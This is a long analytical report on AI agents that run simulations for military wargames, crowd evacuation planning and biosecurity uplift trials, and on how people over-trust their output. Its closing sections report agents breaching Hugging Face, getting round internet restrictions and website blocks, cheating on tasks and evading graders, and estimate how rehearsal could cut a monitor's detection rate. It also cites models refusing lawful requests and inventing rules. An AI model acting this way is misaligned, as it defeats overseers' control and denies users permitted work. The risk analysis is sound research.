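US military analysts commonly use a simulator called AFSIM (Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling) to model weapons platforms and the battles between them. According to *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an analyst normally writes down how each platform should behave, codes this into AFSIM and studies the output to see which did best. APL tested whether a language model could take the analyst's place in this process, and built a system called GenWar Sim around the idea.

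A player first describes an action in ordinary language. AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies* shows a demonstration in which a team has to choose five assets for a mission. The team asks the language model for advice, the model lists options, and the team confirms its orders. The model, which NextGen Defense calls a "translator", then converts the orders into the detailed inputs AFSIM needs. AFSIM computes the outcome, which appears in the chat window.

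The physics is therefore in software that experts wrote, as with the agents that operate OpenFOAM, and the main new risk is a wrong translation. In APL's accounts, the player can catch one when confirming the orders before the run or when looking at the result afterwards. Kevin Mather, who leads the work, told AFCEA's magazine that a planner who thinks a result "didn't quite look right" can rewind the clock and try something else.

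Neither check compares the orders with the inputs. Suppose a player tells the refuelling aircraft to wait 200 kilometres behind the fighters, and the language model enters 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). The fighters run short of fuel and the plan fails. The player confirmed the right orders, so the failure looks like a fault in the plan. Someone who knows AFSIM could find the mistake in the input file, but Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* advertises the system to "even novice users", who lack that knowledge. APL describes the outputs as traceable, so an expert should at least be able to look for such mistakes later.

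Rewinding can also introduce a bias, because people tend to question disappointing results more than welcome ones. If one run in five has a wrong input, and half of these errors make the plan look better than it is while half make it look worse, a team that investigates only disappointing results may fix only the second half. One result in ten would still be wrong, and all of these errors would favour the plan.

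APL also has tools in which language models play people. Its Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE) can simulate a meeting of the National Security Council, and GenWar TTX lets human players question simulated advisers and enemy leaders. Edward White, who leads GenWar TTX, told APL that a user could run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. Those patterns might come from the language model's own tendencies, as in the escalation experiments in the previous section.

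Mather acknowledges that how well language models can replicate an adversary is a much harder question. He thinks it is slightly easier to say how well they can replicate the American staff who play the adversary in ordinary wargames. A model that replicated those staff well would reproduce their idea of the enemy, including any mistakes. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies have asked for versions of GenWar and SAGE that can use highly classified data about adversaries. That data might make the simulated leaders more realistic, but few people outside those agencies could check.

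### The Air Force's first game with WarMatrix

WarMatrix is a US Air Force system that links existing simulators, databases and AI tools. The Air Force first used it operationally in a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. According to the Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), more than 150 people took part, including allied planners. They completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated war, and used physics-based simulation to help decide the outcomes.

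The Air Force says AI accelerated the analysis while human judgement remained central to planning and adjudication. That leaves unclear which parts of the analysis AI did. According to the U.S. Air Force's slide presentation *WarMatrix*, users of the first version can state a commander's intent in plain language, check whether a move is physically feasible, let AFSIM generate the outcomes and keep a log of events. The presentation also shows AI-generated courses of action as a line of development on a roadmap to 2032. The March game may therefore be better evidence for quick simulation and good record-keeping than for plans written by AI.

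Logistics, space and submarine operations are on the same development list, which suggests that the first version covers them only partly, if at all. A simulation could model the physics of every missile correctly and still get the outcome of a campaign wrong because it leaves out a fuel shortage.

The game produced a dataset and, according to the Air Force, useful insights about future forces for its civilian and military leaders. The announcement includes no measure of the insights' quality, such as a comparison with a conventional game on the same questions. The Air Force is nevertheless committed to the system. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 15)* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a report of an $80 million agreement with the contractor CodeMetal for WarMatrix.

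Faster computing may not speed up such a game much further. Stassis of Military Times writes that the Air Force wanted simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, which would simulate a 24-hour move in about nine seconds. But if the players in March completed six or seven moves in ten working days, each move took about one and a half working days, and they probably spent much of that time talking.

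### How much time the systems save

Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, for US commands in the Pacific and Europe. Its contractor, Scale AI, describes teams of agents that help write and test military plans. Tadross and Jonker (2026) write in a January post on the company's blog, *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight, so this capability was still planned at the time. The company's main performance figure comes from a sponsored page for its e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

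| System | Claimed speed | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GenWar Sim | Outcome of a move in about a minute, compared with months | The developers, in an interview with AFCEA |
| APL's AFSIM prototype | A new scenario running in under two weeks | The developer, Johns Hopkins APL |
| WarMatrix | 70–80% less time to develop a wargame or operational plan | The developer and user, the U.S. Air Force |
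| Thunderforge | 36% less planning time | The contractor, Scale AI, in an advertisement |

All of these claims could be true, but they don't measure the same thing. Kelly Diaz, GenWar Lab's program manager, points out that conventional studies, which take three to twelve months, have a much different level of detail. An answer produced in a minute is therefore rougher. It is useful in a discussion where officers would otherwise argue from experience, but it doesn't replace a conventional study.

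The time saving reported for WarMatrix depends on the baseline the Air Force used. According to the slides, a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months, so a saving of 70 to 80% would cut it to about 2.5 to 5.5 months. But in January 2026 Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, said preparation usually takes six months to a year (Heckmann, 2026), which the same percentage saving would cut to about one to four months. The two estimates may cover different stages of the work, and the slides don't show which stages became shorter.

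Scale AI's page does not explain how the company got its 36% figure. Tadross and Jonker complain that operational plans take two years to write and warn that the United States might not have two days in a war with China. Even if the 36% figure is accurate, plans would still take about 15 months, so the saving is small compared with the problem the company wants to solve.

A convincing independent test would give the same planning task to several staffs, let half of them use the system, and record how many hours each staff took. Experienced planners would then grade the plans without knowing which staffs had used it. The grading matters because a staff can finish sooner by checking less. If the system also lets a staff compare more courses of action, the graders should score the plan and ignore its simulated result, because comparing more options inflates the best simulated score.

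### Estimates of losses

Ordinary military planning methods can also be badly wrong. Wargaming Weekly reports in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming? (Part 13)* that a US Army air-defence unit built a specialised AI tool after finding that the wargaming method in its planning process gave unrealistic estimates of casualties and destroyed equipment. The one-sentence item is evidence that the unit needed a better method, but it doesn't include the new tool's estimates, so it doesn't show whether the tool is more accurate.

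A team of experts often referees a conventional wargame. According to an article in War on the Rocks, they study both sides' orders, consult the best available data, debate each engagement and sometimes roll dice. The article defends this method against demands for more numbers and warns that technology can add false precision.

An account in Small Wars Journal describes a wargame in which a language model did the experts' job of working out the results of each turn. An operator submitted the moves with a short prompt, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what had happened, each side's losses, the remaining fuel and what intelligence had discovered. For example, it might estimate that Blue loses 25% of its surface ships per engagement, with a standard deviation of 5%. The officers then spent 60 to 90 seconds questioning the agent and corrected any loss estimates that were too optimistic.

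The officers caught optimistic estimates, which is encouraging, and they had tables of missile calculations to check against. But at 240 words a minute, a person needs three to five minutes just to read the agent's answer. Unless the officers had read it before the meeting, they could check only the parts that caught their attention.

Mistakes in loss rates also compound over successive engagements. A fleet that loses 25% of its ships in each engagement has 32% left after four, while one that loses 35% has 18% left, so an error of ten percentage points can nearly halve the surviving fleet. The stated standard deviation of 5% is not reliable evidence of the likely error unless it comes from data or from repeated runs of a sound model, since a language model can write a plausible spread as easily as a plausible average. It would be safer to have ordinary code calculate the losses from the missile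 tables and the language model explain them.

### A logistics game run a thousand times

The workings of the big military systems are mostly not public. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes a much smaller project in enough detail to show what can go wrong. Chretien, a retired US Army officer, turned his own board game about military supply into a Python program, with coding help from Gemini, a language model.

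The game has two fictional armies on a map of 24 by 33 hexagons. One army has a resilient supply system and deploys in a careful order, while the other attacks more boldly and has fragile supply lines. The program had to move the units, limit what each side could see, resolve combat, track fuel, ammunition and replacements, and choose actions for both sides. Chretien ran 1,000 campaigns with random events.

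The first version of the program measured supply lines as straight-line distances. The formula is correct and the program runs, but convoys have to follow roads around mountains. Suppose a depot is six hexes from a unit in a straight line and twelve by road. A truck that covers six hexes a day would make a round trip every two days in the program and every four days in reality, so the program would show twice as much fuel arriving as the trucks could deliver.

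Running the game 1,000 times averages out chance but does not remove this error, because the same impossible convoys supply the army in every run.

Chretien found such problems by looking for behaviour that seemed implausible to him and tracing it back to a rule. He also found ghost trucks and artificial stalemates. Some decisions that looked irrational made sense once he saw the supply shortage behind them, which is a reason not to delete strange results automatically. He thought he learned more from these errors and corrections than from the final table of wins.

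He is careful not to claim that the game predicts a real war. The program's results matched his belief that the structure of the supply system mattered greatly, but this is weak support because he had designed the game to make supply decisive. The exercise worked well as a test of the game's rules because the person reading the output had designed the game and knew how armies move supplies. A staff officer who asked an agent for the same program and needed the answer within a day might have stopped at the first version.

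### Thirteen thousand people leaving a stadium

The best-documented example of civil use is an evacuation plan for a university graduation ceremony. Li, Das and Shirado worked with the university's emergency team for 16 months, as they report in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025). They knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had made simulations of this kind part of their work.

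The first version had 100 simulated students who received a lockdown announcement and discussed it online. The emergency team wanted to study how misinformation spreads, but didn't trust the simulation because nobody could observe the private chats and overseas conversations it was supposed to imitate. The researchers switched to the graduation ceremony, which happens every year and can be observed. The team objected that the next version, with 500 people in a simplified stadium, lacked aisles, bottlenecks, wheelchair users and the volunteers who direct the crowd. Objections like these drew out knowledge that the team might not have thought to write down.

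By late April 2025 the simulation included 3,000 simulated people and the features it had lacked. The team's disaster recovery director noticed that congestion formed well before the exits, at points where students heading for distant gates ran into each other. The team used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for that year's ceremony.

When the researchers watched the real ceremony in May, more than half the crowd were family and friends. The worst congestion came near the family seats, where students went to find their relatives. The simulation had included no families, so the volunteers had trained with a model that left out the main cause of the crowding. The training may still have been better than the static slides it replaced, but the case shows that an organisation can start using a simulation before anyone has compared it with the real event.

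The final version simulated about 13,000 people, including families. GPT-4.1 chose each person's destination and wrote their messages to others, while ordinary code moved them and prevented collisions. Three members of the emergency team judged that the simulated crowd matched their experience of a normal ceremony. The researchers then simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long it took 80% of people to leave.

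Moving the volunteers to different positions hardly changed the time. Opening an unused exit at the northwest corner cut it by 23%, and opening other exits did little. The university adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review.

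Li and colleagues say that the simulations supported practical decisions and did not produce forecasts. That is a fair description of the volunteer training, but the 23% is a prediction about an exit that nobody has opened, in an emergency that nobody has observed. The comparison with the real ceremony covered people walking out on a normal day, and frightened people may behave differently. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because the exit is close to the worst congestion and the benefit appeared in both emergencies, except when the threat was near that exit. The university can easily check part of the prediction by opening the exit after an ordinary ceremony and timing the crowd.

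### Who checks what

The emergency team could compare the simulation with something it knew. Defense One (2025) published a similar rule for AI in wargames, which rates AI as relatively sound for familiar topics, because people can cross-check the results, riskier for questions that nobody understands well, and riskiest when the game system is also new. By that rule, the graduation ceremony is a good place to start and a war unlike any the planners have studied is a bad one, though demand for simulation may be greatest there.

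Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, believe that language models are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. They want more research into whether such systems are safe and whether people can understand and explain their output, both for this reason and because military organisations already use the models in open-ended wargames to explore the consequences of real decisions.

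Some evidence suggests that current models need outside control. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested language models on military scenarios and doctrine. The models were more reliable at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging whether the use of force was proportionate. Some models invented rules to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. The paper concludes that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without additional controls, and recommends a separate checker that flags uncertainty and passes difficult cases to a human. The test covers doctrine rather than the quality of whole plans, but weighing competing values is a large part of choosing between plans.

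The developers say that people will still make the decisions. Diaz says that GenWar Lab will amplify expert judgement and show human teams which points to examine in depth. The Air Force makes a similar promise for WarMatrix. Tadross and Jonker, by contrast, want commanders to move from being "in the loop", where they review every piece of data, to being "on the loop", where they set the intent and direct the machine's logic.

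How much protection human review gives depends on the number of results. If ten officers divide a thousand overnight simulations among themselves and each spends an hour reviewing, each simulation gets 36 seconds. In practice, the officers would read a summary, and the software that writes it would determine which assumptions they see. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that these tools can contribute to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. It recommends purchasing standards that cover reliability and how well people can monitor the system.

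A buyer of GenWar Sim or WarMatrix could easily apply one such standard by writing a hundred orders, having experienced analysts code them for AFSIM by hand, and counting how often the language model's inputs differ from the analysts' in a way that changes the outcome. A live exercise could then compare the simulator's fuel use and flight times with readings from instruments on the aircraft. Neither test would show whether the simulated enemy makes the choices a real one would.

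## Evidence on the hazards this ability adds

Officers and emergency planners could act in good faith on a wrong result from one of these agents. Someone else could use the same kind of agent to plan an attack, and an agent could pursue an end that nobody authorised. These hazards exist even without a simulator, because a language model that only gives advice and writes code can already mislead an official, help a criminal or break into a computer. The evidence needed here is therefore on how much worse the ability to simulate makes each hazard.

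### People who trust wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a model with a record of right advice. Without that feedback, the model with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%.

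The questions were hard enough that people in a pretest got 47% of them right, about what guessing would give, and the rules barred participants from looking anything up. The result therefore applies best to people who can't check the advice, such as a planner who needs an answer about an untried action. A health office that uses weekly flu forecasts finds out every week how good they are, but an office that uses an agent to plan an evacuation may not find out how good the plan is until the evacuation takes place.

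Professionals trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

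Pathologists estimating the proportion of tumour cells in a sample were harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29, so the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

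AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Across five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to an AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the AI was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people rely on the AI less and override it more often. For an office without a modeller, "we don't know" is often the right answer because it prompts someone to call an expert.

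An accident at Meta in March 2026 shows that an agent can cause harm just by giving bad advice. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an in-house agent posted a wrong answer to a technical question on a staff forum, and an employee acted on it. As a result, engineers without permission had access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said the employee who dealt with the agent knew it was a bot and that further checks would have prevented the accident.

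### Is a simulation more convincing than a sentence?

To test directly whether a simulation makes planners more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, researchers would have to give them the same one twice, once as a plain sentence and once supported by a simulation. The closest experiments use citations, explanations and richer displays instead of simulations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, showed 46 physicians an AI system's answers to dermatology questions, along with the sources it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But they were more likely to accept wrong advice when they thought a citation supported it. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases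 when they thought no citation supported the AI's wrong answer, and in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

There were few cases, and the physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, so those who already found an answer persuasive may also have judged its sources favorably. Still, a simulation resembles a citation in that it looks like evidence from outside the language model, even if the model wrote the simulation's inputs.

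A richer display can make people accept more advice without making them better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Between the plainest and the richest display, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, and the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and overriding wrong advice gives the right answer, the richer display changes the share of right decisions by

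9.6p − 8.4(1 − p) percentage points

When the agent's reliability, p, is 0.75, the richer display improves decisions by about five points. It makes them worse when p is below 0.47. EasyFoam, the fluid-flow agent, produced 6 acceptable results in 72 finished runs on the harder benchmark, which gives a p of about 0.08. If people reacted to such an agent in the same way, the richer display would make their decisions about seven points worse. The danger of a persuasive presentation therefore depends on the agent's reliability, which the user often doesn't know.

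The evidence that precise numbers cause misplaced trust is mixed. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wide range, but also picked the precise one when asked which they would be more sceptical about. For weather and climate, people trusted a single figure less than a range. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, adding decimal places made estimates of health risks slightly less believable. A forecast of 1,532 beds may therefore look no more credible than one of 1,500. The graphs, the named solver and the account of how the agent got the number seem more likely to persuade people.

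Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied such accounts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) by asking 125 people to judge a language model's answers to exam problems too difficult for the participants to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows how many answers people accepted as correct. The last column is calculated from the study's published accuracy figures.

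| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade without informing seems too harsh. With such explanations, people accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. Each group made about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be chance. The results do support showing the case against an answer as well as the case for it. A planning agent could do this by listing the simulated conditions under which its recommended plan fails.

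Knowing that an AI lacks an important fact doesn't fully protect people from relying on it too much, either. Participants in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) were told that the AI had no information on one crucial feature of the decision, but showing them its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to about 81.7%. An officer who knows that a combat simulator leaves out fuel shortages is in much the same position. Someone who already favours a plan has a further reason to overlook the gap, because a favourable simulation makes the decision look as if it came from the analysis.

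### The checks that people make

A simulation also gives the user more to check. Anyone can question a recommendation to close schools, but few officials can inspect the code of an epidemic model.

Scientists who program tend to check AI-written code informally. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' descriptions of a recent task. About 53% said they ran the code, while 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These figures may understate testing, because O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases such as "I tested the suggestion" as running the code. But merely running code does not reveal silent failures, in which the code runs without an error and gives a wrong result. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported.

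Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied tasks closer to planning. They showed marketing and sales professionals descriptions of an AI's data analyses, warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most mistakes. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of ten participants noticed.

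When Virk and Liu set out the analysis in separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the mistake. When Virk and Liu also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it, possibly because the technical alternatives distracted them. The groups were small and the language model was old, so the exact figures matter little. The mistake is still a useful example because people can see that one price isn't a range without knowing statistics. The same people would find it much harder to notice an error in a solver's boundary conditions that produced no warning.

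A simulator probably adds a real accident hazard, because it moves errors into files that most users don't read and surrounds the answer with material that tends to make users more likely to accept it. It could also reduce the hazard if the harness used it to show where the plan fails. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### Planning an attack

Simulation could also let a person with less expertise plan something harmful. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the improvement an AI system brings to a task, and most public trials of uplift in planning concern biological weapons.

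In an early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) used red teams, groups of experts who play the attacker. *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a summary by their employer, the research organisation RAND, reports that some teams had the internet and others also had a language model, and that the models of that time made no measurable difference to the risk. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating this result as conclusive. The study had 15 groups of about three people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It is now mainly useful as a design that later trials could improve on.

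Anthropic ran a trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the set-up. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

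Anthropic's chief scientist told Time that the model had advised novices better than earlier models did (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). But Anthropic also found that the model made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding, according to The Stack. The company added stricter safeguards as a precaution, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

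This kind of trial measures whether a plan covers the steps that experts expect, not whether the plan would work. Simulation could affect whether it works. An adviser can write a plausible plan, but a simulator might let an inexperienced person find and correct a part that fails, without a physical test that could fail visibly or injure them.

That would require an agent to operate specialist scientific models reliably, and there is little public evidence on whether agents can. The Stack reports that Claude Opus 4 couldn't consistently carry out short tasks in computational biology, even with specialist tools. A later Anthropic system card, which reports a model's safety tests, has separate entries for computational biology, bioinformatics and a virology uplift trial. A trial that combined them, with novices using an agent to model and revise a plan, would test this hazard more directly.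 Publishing its details would be unwise, so outsiders might see only a summary.

An attacker would also have to tell the correct runs from those that fail silently, which takes a reference solution or an expert. A novice has neither, and an expert needs the agent less. Someone planning a crime can't easily ask a colleague to review the model or compare it with measurements. Silent failures therefore offer some protection, although an attack based on a wrong model may still hurt people.

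### Materials, skill and access

Sceptics reply that carrying out a plan to cause mass harm has always been harder than making one. It requires materials, a place to work and practical skill, and a simulator provides none of these.

The best public test of that view measures laboratory work rather than planning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks and assigned them a series of standard virology tasks. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Of the novices with language models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without them.

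So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the results. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants found videos more helpful than any single language model, and the models often gave wrong technical details. These findings fit the sceptical view that practical skill is hard to get from text.

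It doesn't follow that better planning adds nothing. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the plan is sound, the person gets the materials and access, and the person carries out the work. With chances of p, a and h for these stages, the overall chance is

p × a × h

If the chances are 20%, 10% and 5%, the combined chance is 0.1%. An agent that raises the first chance to 40% doubles the combined chance to 0.2%, even though practical skill is still the bottleneck. The risk from one such person stays low, as the sceptics say, but a doubling matters when the possible harm is very large or many people try.

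The formula makes the doubtful assumption that people whose plans would have failed without the agent are as good at the later stages as people who didn't need its help. In the laboratory trial, the language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, yet no more of its members completed the whole sequence than in the other group. Help with the early steps may mostly have let people reach later steps before failing. Only nine people finished in total, which is too few to tell.

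The bottleneck also differs between attackers. Physical materials hardly matter in a cyberattack, for example. A professional team may already have the materials, skill and access but lack someone who can model what would happen. Simulation would help that team more than a lone novice, and the trials with novices don't measure that benefit.

### Where the developers draw their lines

Anthropic and OpenAI set their own danger thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and restricted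 access to the model's full cyber abilities.

Both judgements fit the idea that help matters most when the user already has everything else the work requires, or when the work needs no laboratory. They are weak evidence about simulation, because a threshold covers many abilities and neither company has attributed its decision to simulation.

Outsiders also have reason to question the tests behind such decisions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models had scored near the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Those tests can no longer show whether a new model is more dangerous than the last, and the laboratory trial suggests that a high score is weak evidence of what a novice can do with the model's help. The companies have information that outsiders lack, such as how a model behaves without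 safeguards. An independent body with the same access could check whether the companies draw the right conclusions from it.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they turned an internal software registry into an unauthorised message board, coordinated their work and found ways around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. The breach took place over several days. No person ordered it, and the agents were trying to succeed at their tasks.

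Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that by May 2026 a database kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already held 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models gained access to real systems during tests. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta traced their incidents to test environments that someone had left connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents worked around their limits.

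ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies also blamed the agents' cheating on tasks that were too hard or impossible. This is worrying for anyone who wants a planning agent, since real emergencies also produce requests that nobody can fulfil by permitted means.

Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one of OpenAI's cases, in which an internal model tried to get hospital-bed figures, which a health planner might well want, from a government website. After the site blocked its request, the model kept trying until it found a way round the block and downloaded data covering 24 years. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it didn't stop. A second AI model graded the answers and did not consistently flag the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher,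 has suggested that a grader that misses cheating can make it more likely, because it still rewards the result.

Together the incidents show that agents can pursue an unauthorised goal for days, divide the work and leave messages for each other. They also show that companies were slow to notice. In October OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not discovered until August or September. Anthropic initially missed its fourth incident because an AI search of 141,000 transcripts did not find it.

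These accounts contain no sign that any agent built a simulator to plan its actions. The agents seem to have explored the real systems directly. But the reports concentrate on unauthorised access, so they might omit a plan that an agent tested in its own workspace. The closest example is Rodionov's puzzle-playing agent, which appears to have practised on a second copy of its game.

Such rehearsal could make an agent harder to catch. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each unauthorised attempt. An agent that needs 40 attempts would then have an 87% chance of being detected. The Schema harness cut the number of lives GPT-6 Astra lost in text-based games by 65%. If rehearsal cut the number of attempts by the same proportion, to 14, the chance of detection would fall to about 51%. The actual reduction might be far smaller, because a real network has hidden parts and owners who can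 change it, which makes it much harder to reproduce than a game.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from the same month as the Hugging Face attack, reports no new concerning signs that the model pursues goals its developers don't intend. It rates this risk as very low for the company's earlier Fable 5. These are the developer's own assessments. They are consistent with the incidents, because a model that rarely exceeds its instructions can still do so when it runs many thousands of times in a badly sealed environment.

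Writing a simulator can also make an agent easier to supervise. If a plan is written as code, with a predicted result for every step, a person or another program can inspect it before the agent acts. If the health office's agent has permission to read public bed counts, the harness can reject any plan that includes logging in to a hospital's system. That protection works only if the agent has to act through the harness and can't change its permissions, a condition OpenAI's agents got around in July.

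## Which capability trends would raise the hazards most

Whether an agent works for a health office, helps a criminal or pursues an end that nobody authorised, it has to get through a long series of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability

p^n

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time. This improvement of less than one percentage point raises the length of plan that an agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. That length is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the probability of getting each step right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks.

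The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that language models made more mistakes when the record of their work already contained some. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced the effect.

Failures also cluster by task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Retrying therefore helps with only some tasks.

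Repair can change the result even more. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, repairs a share c of its errors, and damages a correct step with probability f while trying to fix it. The remaining error rate is about

e(1 − c) + f

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps (e) and corrects 90% of them (c), the remaining error rate is 0.1%, the same as if the agent had been ten times more accurate, as long as it never damages correct work. If it also damages 0.5% of correct steps (f), the remaining rate is 0.6%, and the task length it completes half the time falls from 693 steps to 115. Such damage occurred in the carbon dioxide experiments, where one of the critic's seven acceptable corrections also changed an unrelated setting.

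### Detecting errors and acting on them

EasyFoam produced acceptable results in 6 of its 72 finished runs, and the table uses those counts to show how accurate a check has to be. It assumes the check approves all 6 good runs and some share of the 66 bad ones.

| Share of bad runs the check approves | Bad runs approved | Approved runs that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 66 | 8% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 48% |
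| 1% | 0.7 | 90% |

If a check catches nine in ten bad runs, about half of the runs it approves are still wrong. Users need a check that catches closer to 99% of bad runs, and the earlier experiments suggest that agents fall well short of that when there is no known answer.

Agents can also find a fault and fail to correct it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before the papers were public. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, and asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

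The agents had put their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. No review recommended acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

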